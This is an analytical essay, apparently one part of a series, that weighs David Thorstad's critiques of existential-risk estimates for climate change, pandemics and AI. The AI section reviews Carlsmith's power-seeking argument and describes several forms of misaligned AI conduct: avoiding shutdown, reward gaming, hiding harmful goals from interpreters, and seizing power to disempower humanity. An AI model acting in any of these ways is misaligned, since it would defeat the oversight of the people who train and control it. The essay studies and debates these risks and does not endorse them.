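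War is the most important omission. A commenter on *Climate change problem profile*, an overview for people choosing what to work on, wrote that essentially no serious researcher sees a significant chance of climate change directly causing extinction, and wanted to hear more about indirect risk instead. By that standard, the harms in Parts 3 and 4 are the easier part of Thorstad's case.

Halstead thinks warming is most likely to cause a war between countries by damaging harvests. The damage could lead to civil conflict, which could draw in other states. So far, poverty and weak government have been much more important causes of civil war than the climate. He can see warming contributing to a war between India and Pakistan, or between India and China, but finds it hard to see how it would be an important cause of war between the United States and either Russia or China.

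A rough calculation shows why Halstead's range for indirect risk is so wide. He cites forecasters who give an 8% chance of thermonuclear war by 2070. Suppose warming is responsible for 1% of that danger, and 1% of such wars permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The risk is then 0.08 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 125,000. If both shares are 10%, it rises to about 1 in 1,250. This is an illustration, not Halstead's own model, but it gives almost the same range. The higher shares are hard to defend, given his doubts about the largest nuclear powers and Ord's remark that there is no scientifically known route from nuclear war to humanity's end, but nobody has good evidence for the lower shares either.

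### How much can Thorstad rely on Halstead?

Scales's complaint that Thorstad was only comparing two effective altruists is partly unfair, because Halstead's report is mostly a survey of other people's research. Nineteen people reviewed the report, including climate scientists, a food policy specialist, a conflict scholar and a member of the protest group Extinction Rebellion. Halstead said on the forum that he seldom disagrees with the IPCC, and that the main exceptions are his rejection of one high estimate of economic damage and his views on ecosystem collapse.

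But he also warned that the reviewers might not agree with everything he wrote. Critics asked him to publish the reviewers' comments, as the IPCC does, and noted that commenting on a shared document isn't formal peer review. Staying close to the IPCC also doesn't resolve the extreme cases, which matter most for existential risk. A climate scientist who joined the discussion had seen no strong evidence that the panel systematically understates risks, but agreed that it says too little about unlikely, very severe outcomes.

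How serious this is depends on what Thorstad wants to prove. If he wants to show that a well-informed longtermist can study the same question as Ord and reach a far lower number, Halstead's report is enough. But the claim that no large estimate has a credible scientific basis covers everyone's research, so to defend it he would need to answer *Climate Endgame* and the projection by Richards and colleagues directly. Halstead wrote his report before that projection appeared. Thorstad does not ignore the wider literature. In December 2022 he told readers that he was glad to see *Climate Endgame* in a leading journal and asked them for other good work on worst cases.

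### Collapse without recovery

The evidence on food, heat and rising seas supports Thorstad's view that extinction is very unlikely even in the worst cases, but it doesn't answer the objection that civilization could collapse and never recover.

The chance that warming causes a permanent collapse is the chance that it causes a worldwide collapse multiplied by the chance that the survivors never rebuild. If one such collapse in twenty were permanent, Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 would require a 2% chance that warming causes a collapse, and an estimate of 1 in 100,000 would require only a 0.02% chance. Halstead's evidence makes 2% look too high for the warming we now expect. But ruling out 0.02% would take far more confidence than anyone should have in a forecast about the whole of civilization.

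We know even less about recovery. Past collapses were local, and other societies remained to trade with the survivors or resettle their land. Halstead says extreme warming would make recovery harder, and carbon dioxide levels would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to normal. MacAskill has worried that people rebuilding an industrial economy would find the most accessible coal already gone, while Ord thinks they would still have enough. Survivors would at least inherit books, scrap metal and crops that earlier farmers spent thousands of years breeding.

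## What does the climate case show about estimates of AI and biological risk?

Ord ranks unaligned AI as the largest existential risk, at 1 in 10, followed by engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, with climate change far lower at 1 in 1,000. Other longtermists mostly rank these risks in the same order. 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organization, argues in its *Climate change problem profile* that warming is very unlikely to cause extinction directly. It accepts that warming could make other dangers worse, but considers it "less important to reduce upstream issues" than to work on those dangers directly.

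Some critics think effective altruists dismiss climate change too easily. Noah Scales wrote that they regularly denied it was a global catastrophic risk, which they did with no other such risk. Thorstad, by contrast, says that even their low estimate of the existential risk from climate change is too high. In an October 2025 interview, he told Jacob Haimes, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, that people who push climate change as an existential risk are wrong, and so are people who see no need to work on it because it isn't one.

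Both complaints can be true, since one is about priorities and the other is about a probability. Suppose Ord's estimate is 100 times too high for climate change and 1,000 times too high for AI. The true risks would then be 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The existential risk from climate change would be a tenth of the risk from AI, rather than a hundredth, as Ord estimates. Longtermists would then be exaggerating the risk from climate change while still neglecting it relative to AI. And if all existential risks are that small, ordinary deaths and damage should count for more when people decide what to work on, which also favors climate change. But some critics who stress systemic risk think Ord's estimate for climate change is too low, which contradicts Thorstad's view that it is too high.

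### From climate change to less tractable risks

Correcting the climate figure hardly changes Ord's total. If the hazards are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each one. A total risk of 1 in 6 means a 5/6 chance of escaping. Taking out a climate risk of 0.1% raises this to

(5/6) / 0.999 = 0.8342,

so the total risk falls from 16.67% to 16.58%. Taking out AI in the same way would lower it to 7.4%. If AI and engineered pandemics were each ten times less likely than Ord thinks, the total would be about 5.5%.

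Thorstad thinks the climate error is a sign of larger errors elsewhere. He draws lessons from it in Part 5, the last of his climate posts, and gives the full argument in an interview with Leah Pierson and Sophie Gibert on their podcast *Bio(un)ethical*. He argues that researchers studied asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war closely and found each very unlikely to cause human extinction. Longtermists then moved their concern to AI and engineered pandemics, where there is much less evidence to check. Thorstad calls this "regression to the inscrutable" and compares it to the boy who cried wolf. He said that when the more plausible risks turned out to be so unlikely to cause extinction, estimates for the remaining ones should have gone "down pretty heavily, too".

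Pierson objected that the ranking might still be reasonable, because if we can show that asteroids and warming are not much of a threat, any remaining worry should be about things we can't check. Thorstad agreed that any large risk this century must come from sources that are hard to evaluate, but he doesn't think there is a large risk.

Gibert compared the problem to the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence in a book but also believes the book contains a mistake. Thorstad answered that it depends on what we know at the start. If we know that one of 50 sentences is false, and the first 49 check out, the last one must be false. Without that knowledge, 49 true sentences are a reason to trust the fiftieth. In the same way, ruling out the familiar dangers should make us more afraid of AI only if we have a separate reason to think something will probably destroy us soon.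 The logic is right, but it doesn't count against Ord, who estimates the risk from AI directly rather than by elimination.

### How far should other estimates fall?

Ben Garfinkel, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, noticed the same pattern and drew a different conclusion. When people first hear of a possible threat to human survival, he wrote, they might reasonably give it about a 10% chance. In about nine cases in ten, closer study would make them less worried. Climate researchers can do that study, but people who study AI have to rely on loose analogies, abstract arguments and the behavior of current systems, which may differ greatly from later ones. So they stay worried, partly because they lack evidence that would reassure them.

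Garfinkel thinks this can be rational. When evidence is scarce, a person may expect that clearer thinking would show AI to be no big deal, and still be unable to rule out that it would show something much worse.

A rough calculation shows how much a run of false alarms should lower an initial estimate of 10%. Suppose that estimate carries as much weight as having seen one of ten possible threats turn out to be real. Thorstad lists five failed candidates, counting earthquakes. Adding these five false alarms gives one real threat in fifteen, or about 7%. If the initial estimate carries only a tenth of that weight, the same five cases lower it to 0.1/6, or 1.7%. Both are substantial cuts, but getting down to 1 in 1,000 would take 990 false alarms on the first assumption and 99 on the second.

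Thorstad reaches a far lower estimate of the risk because he starts from a far lower one, and the starting estimate affects the result more than anything we have learned about the climate. He told Pierson and Gibert that humans are hard to kill and that many species last for millions of years. Garfinkel also leans toward a low starting estimate and feels he has to be argued up from it, but he says it is very unclear how anyone should choose one.

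Climate change is also a poor sample of existential risk estimates. Thorstad picked it partly because a frequently cited estimate seemed much too high, so the error he found there is weak evidence of how common such errors are. It does count against Ord's other figures, but much less against estimates that other people reached by other methods. On biological risk, Thorstad found that the range of estimates published by the researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie was often orders of magnitude below the estimates of leading effective altruists.

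Pierson pointed out that effective altruists had warned about pandemics before COVID-19 and about AI before most people cared. Thorstad replied that they had warned of *existential* disasters, which haven't happened, and that some of their forerunners had been just as frightened of self-replicating nanotechnology. He is right that a warning about pandemics in general is a much weaker claim than a warning about existential ones. But the lack of a catastrophe so far proves little, because even if the risk is 1 in 6 per century, as Ord estimates, the chance of getting through any one decade is about 98%.

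### AI: Thorstad's review of Carlsmith

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the danger from AI into six claims about the world by 2070. He gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities together. Thorstad was one of the reviewers who gave their own probabilities.

| Claim | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Carlsmith ÷ Thorstad |
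|---|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI agents at a feasible cost | 65% | 75% | 0.9 |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 0.1% | 400 |
| Some misaligned agents seek power in high-impact ways | 65% | 30% | 2 |
| This grows into the disempowerment of all humanity | 40% | 0.5% | 80 |
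| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 1 |
| All six | about 5% | about 0.00002% | about 230,000 |

Thorstad's estimate is about 1 in 5 million. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%. Thorstad says that for a while, the top comment about his estimate on the forum LessWrong was from someone who had "guffawed" at it.

Most of the gap comes from two rows, disempowerment and the difficulty of alignment. If Thorstad had accepted Carlsmith's figures for those two and kept the rest of his own, he would have reached about 0.7%, close to the 0.4% and 0.5% that two other skeptical reviewers gave. The twelve reviewers' estimates ranged from Thorstad's to above 77%, with a median between 2% and 3.5%. Thorstad reviewed the report before he began the climate series, so his estimate can't rest on lessons from the series and has to be judged by what he says about AI.

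Thorstad discussed Carlsmith's report in 2023, in Parts 6 to 8 of the series, and has since developed the argument into a paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026). It examines the idea that agents with very different goals will all seek power because power is useful for almost anything. Thorstad accepts that power would help most agents get what they want. But he argues this doesn't mean they will seek it, let alone seek so much that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

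An AI might lack such scruples if its training went wrong. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepts that such things happen but says that many of the examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the failure that Carlsmith's argument depends on. Language models understand morality and instructions much better. He told GPT-4o, released in 2024, that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence for a probability of 0.1%, because it shows that the model could recognize the right thing to say, while the worry is about what more capable systems will do when they act on their own.

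His reply to a mathematical argument is stronger. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain model, most ways of assigning values to outcomes favor keeping options open. Shutdown closes off options, so most assignments favor avoiding it. Thorstad objects that counting assignments doesn't tell us which one an agent will have. For example, he could help an old woman across the street, or he could rob, blackmail or murder her. Adding more crimes increases the number of value assignments that favor crime without making him more likely to commit one. An agent's values depend on how it acquires them, which for an AI means through training.

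Work since his 2023 posts supports both sides. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but he argues that disempowering humanity could close off options, such as by leaving fewer agents to interact with. But Thorstad acknowledges in his paper that even current AI systems remain difficult to interpret, despite recent advances, and that agents with harmful goals may have reason to hide them. If nobody can reliably check which goals training has produced, it is very hard to be 99.9% sure that alignment won't be the main difficulty.

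### Biological risk: who has to prove what?

Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, examines Ord's estimates of existential risk from pandemics, which are 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. For climate change, Thorstad could compare Ord's estimate with Halstead's report, but for pandemics he relies on three earlier posts that collect reasons why specialists doubt a pandemic could end humanity. He then argues that Ord needs especially strong arguments to overcome those doubts and doesn't supply them.

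Thorstad says that much of Ord's chapter consists of facts that both sides accept. Past disasters that fell far short of ending civilization don't show that a much worse one is likely, and the fact that some people would want a catastrophe doesn't show that anyone could cause one. Ord closes his case by asking what will happen once such people have the means, and Thorstad replies that "questions are not arguments".

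The figure for natural pandemics has a different weakness. Ord reasons from the fossil record that the risk of extinction was once below 1 in 2,000 per century, so it would have to be at least 20 times larger to reach 1% today. This sets a rough upper limit, but Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 and a risk of 1 in a billion are both below it, and Thorstad finds nothing in the chapter that supports one over the other.

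Thorstad also wrote that nobody believes 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. One reader replied that the right comparison is with 10,000 *different* natural pandemics, some of them far deadlier. This objection seems correct. Another reader pointed out that Ord's estimate runs to 2100, and that studies of what amateur biologists can do in 2023 are weak evidence of what they could do in 2085. This limits what Thorstad can conclude from present-day evidence, though Ord has no data from those later decades either.

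A forum reader who generally likes Thorstad's work made a more damaging complaint. Thorstad wrote that most experts were deeply skeptical of estimates like Ord's, but the only skeptics the reader found in Part 10 were a group of health researchers at King's College, a panel that one of them had convened, and one other team. Thorstad also cited a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, cut their median estimate of existential risk from biology from 0.1% to 0.01%. He left out that specialists in the same tournament raised theirs from 0.7% to 1%. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is a little over three times the specialists' figure, which is about the margin of error he allowed.

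Thorstad gave a partial answer in his remarks to Pierson and Gibert. When Pierson listed similar forecasts and asked whether everyone who predicts high risks is getting it wrong, he said "more or less". He thinks the individual answers vary too widely to carry much information, and averaging them gives high numbers more influence. Skill at predicting the next year or two may also not carry over to a whole century. But if these objections are right, the superforecasters' 0.01% is no more reliable than the specialists' 1%, and he can't use it against Ord. His criticism of Ord's reasoning doesn't depend on an expert consensus, and it would have been stronger if he hadn't claimed there was one.

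### Is a 1% chance enough?

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks that this kind of criticism often misses the point. He argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. If a theory implies that the future holds 10^16 lives, giving the theory 1% credence still gives an expected 10^14 lives. Showing only that the theory is unproven, or probably false, therefore doesn't show that we can ignore it.

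Chappell was responding to Thorstad's work on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Longtermists who think risk is high need a hypothesis like this, because if every century were as dangerous as Ord thinks this one is, humanity wouldn't last long enough for the distant future to matter much.

In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (December 2025), Thorstad called Chappell's move "the nontrivial probability gambit" and objected that it involves assigning probabilities without new evidence. Anyone can make up a high-stakes story, and his example is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give it a probability below 10^-100. The time of perils is far less silly, but he says the versions behind the largest value estimates combine four strong claims. Risk must be around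 10 to 20% this century, fall within a few centuries, fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and then stay low for perhaps a million years or more. If each claim has about a 1 in 3 chance given the ones before it, the probability of all four is about 1%, and if each has a 1 in 10 chance, it is 1 in 10,000.

He also argues that longtermists can't keep making this move without weakening their case. In Bostrom's conservative calculation, a tiny reduction in risk is worth 10^8 lives. Suppose that value depends on four doubtful assumptions, each with a 1% chance of being true given the others. Multiplying by 0.01 four times reduces it to one life. Longtermists who start from 10^52 future people would still have a very large value after the same reduction, but their whole argument then depends on that number.

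Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said he was explaining how expected value works, and that his 1% was only an illustration for readers who share roughly his starting beliefs. He had also allowed for opposite possibilities that cancel out the stakes, and he found the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils. In his view, Thorstad had treated "inconclusive" as "negligible" in his published paper. Another commenter thought the dispute was really over whether the time of perils deserves a very low probability, say below 1 in 10,000. That seems right, because Chappell's arithmetic is sound but doesn't show whether to start from 1% or from something much smaller.

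The same arithmetic is a problem for very low risk estimates, including Thorstad's and Halstead's. If Carlsmith's 5% estimate is given even a 1% chance of being right, the risk is at least 1 in 2,000, about 2,500 times Thorstad's 0.00002%. To stay near that figure, Thorstad would have to give Carlsmith's estimate less than about a 1 in 250,000 chance of being right. Yet ten of the twelve reviewers put the risk at 0.4% or more, and Carlsmith's argument isn't a made-up story like the time of carols. Thorstad has been more cautious about existential risk as a whole. He has said that, if pressed, he would put it a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's 1 in 6, or roughly 1 in 600, which is much easier to defend.
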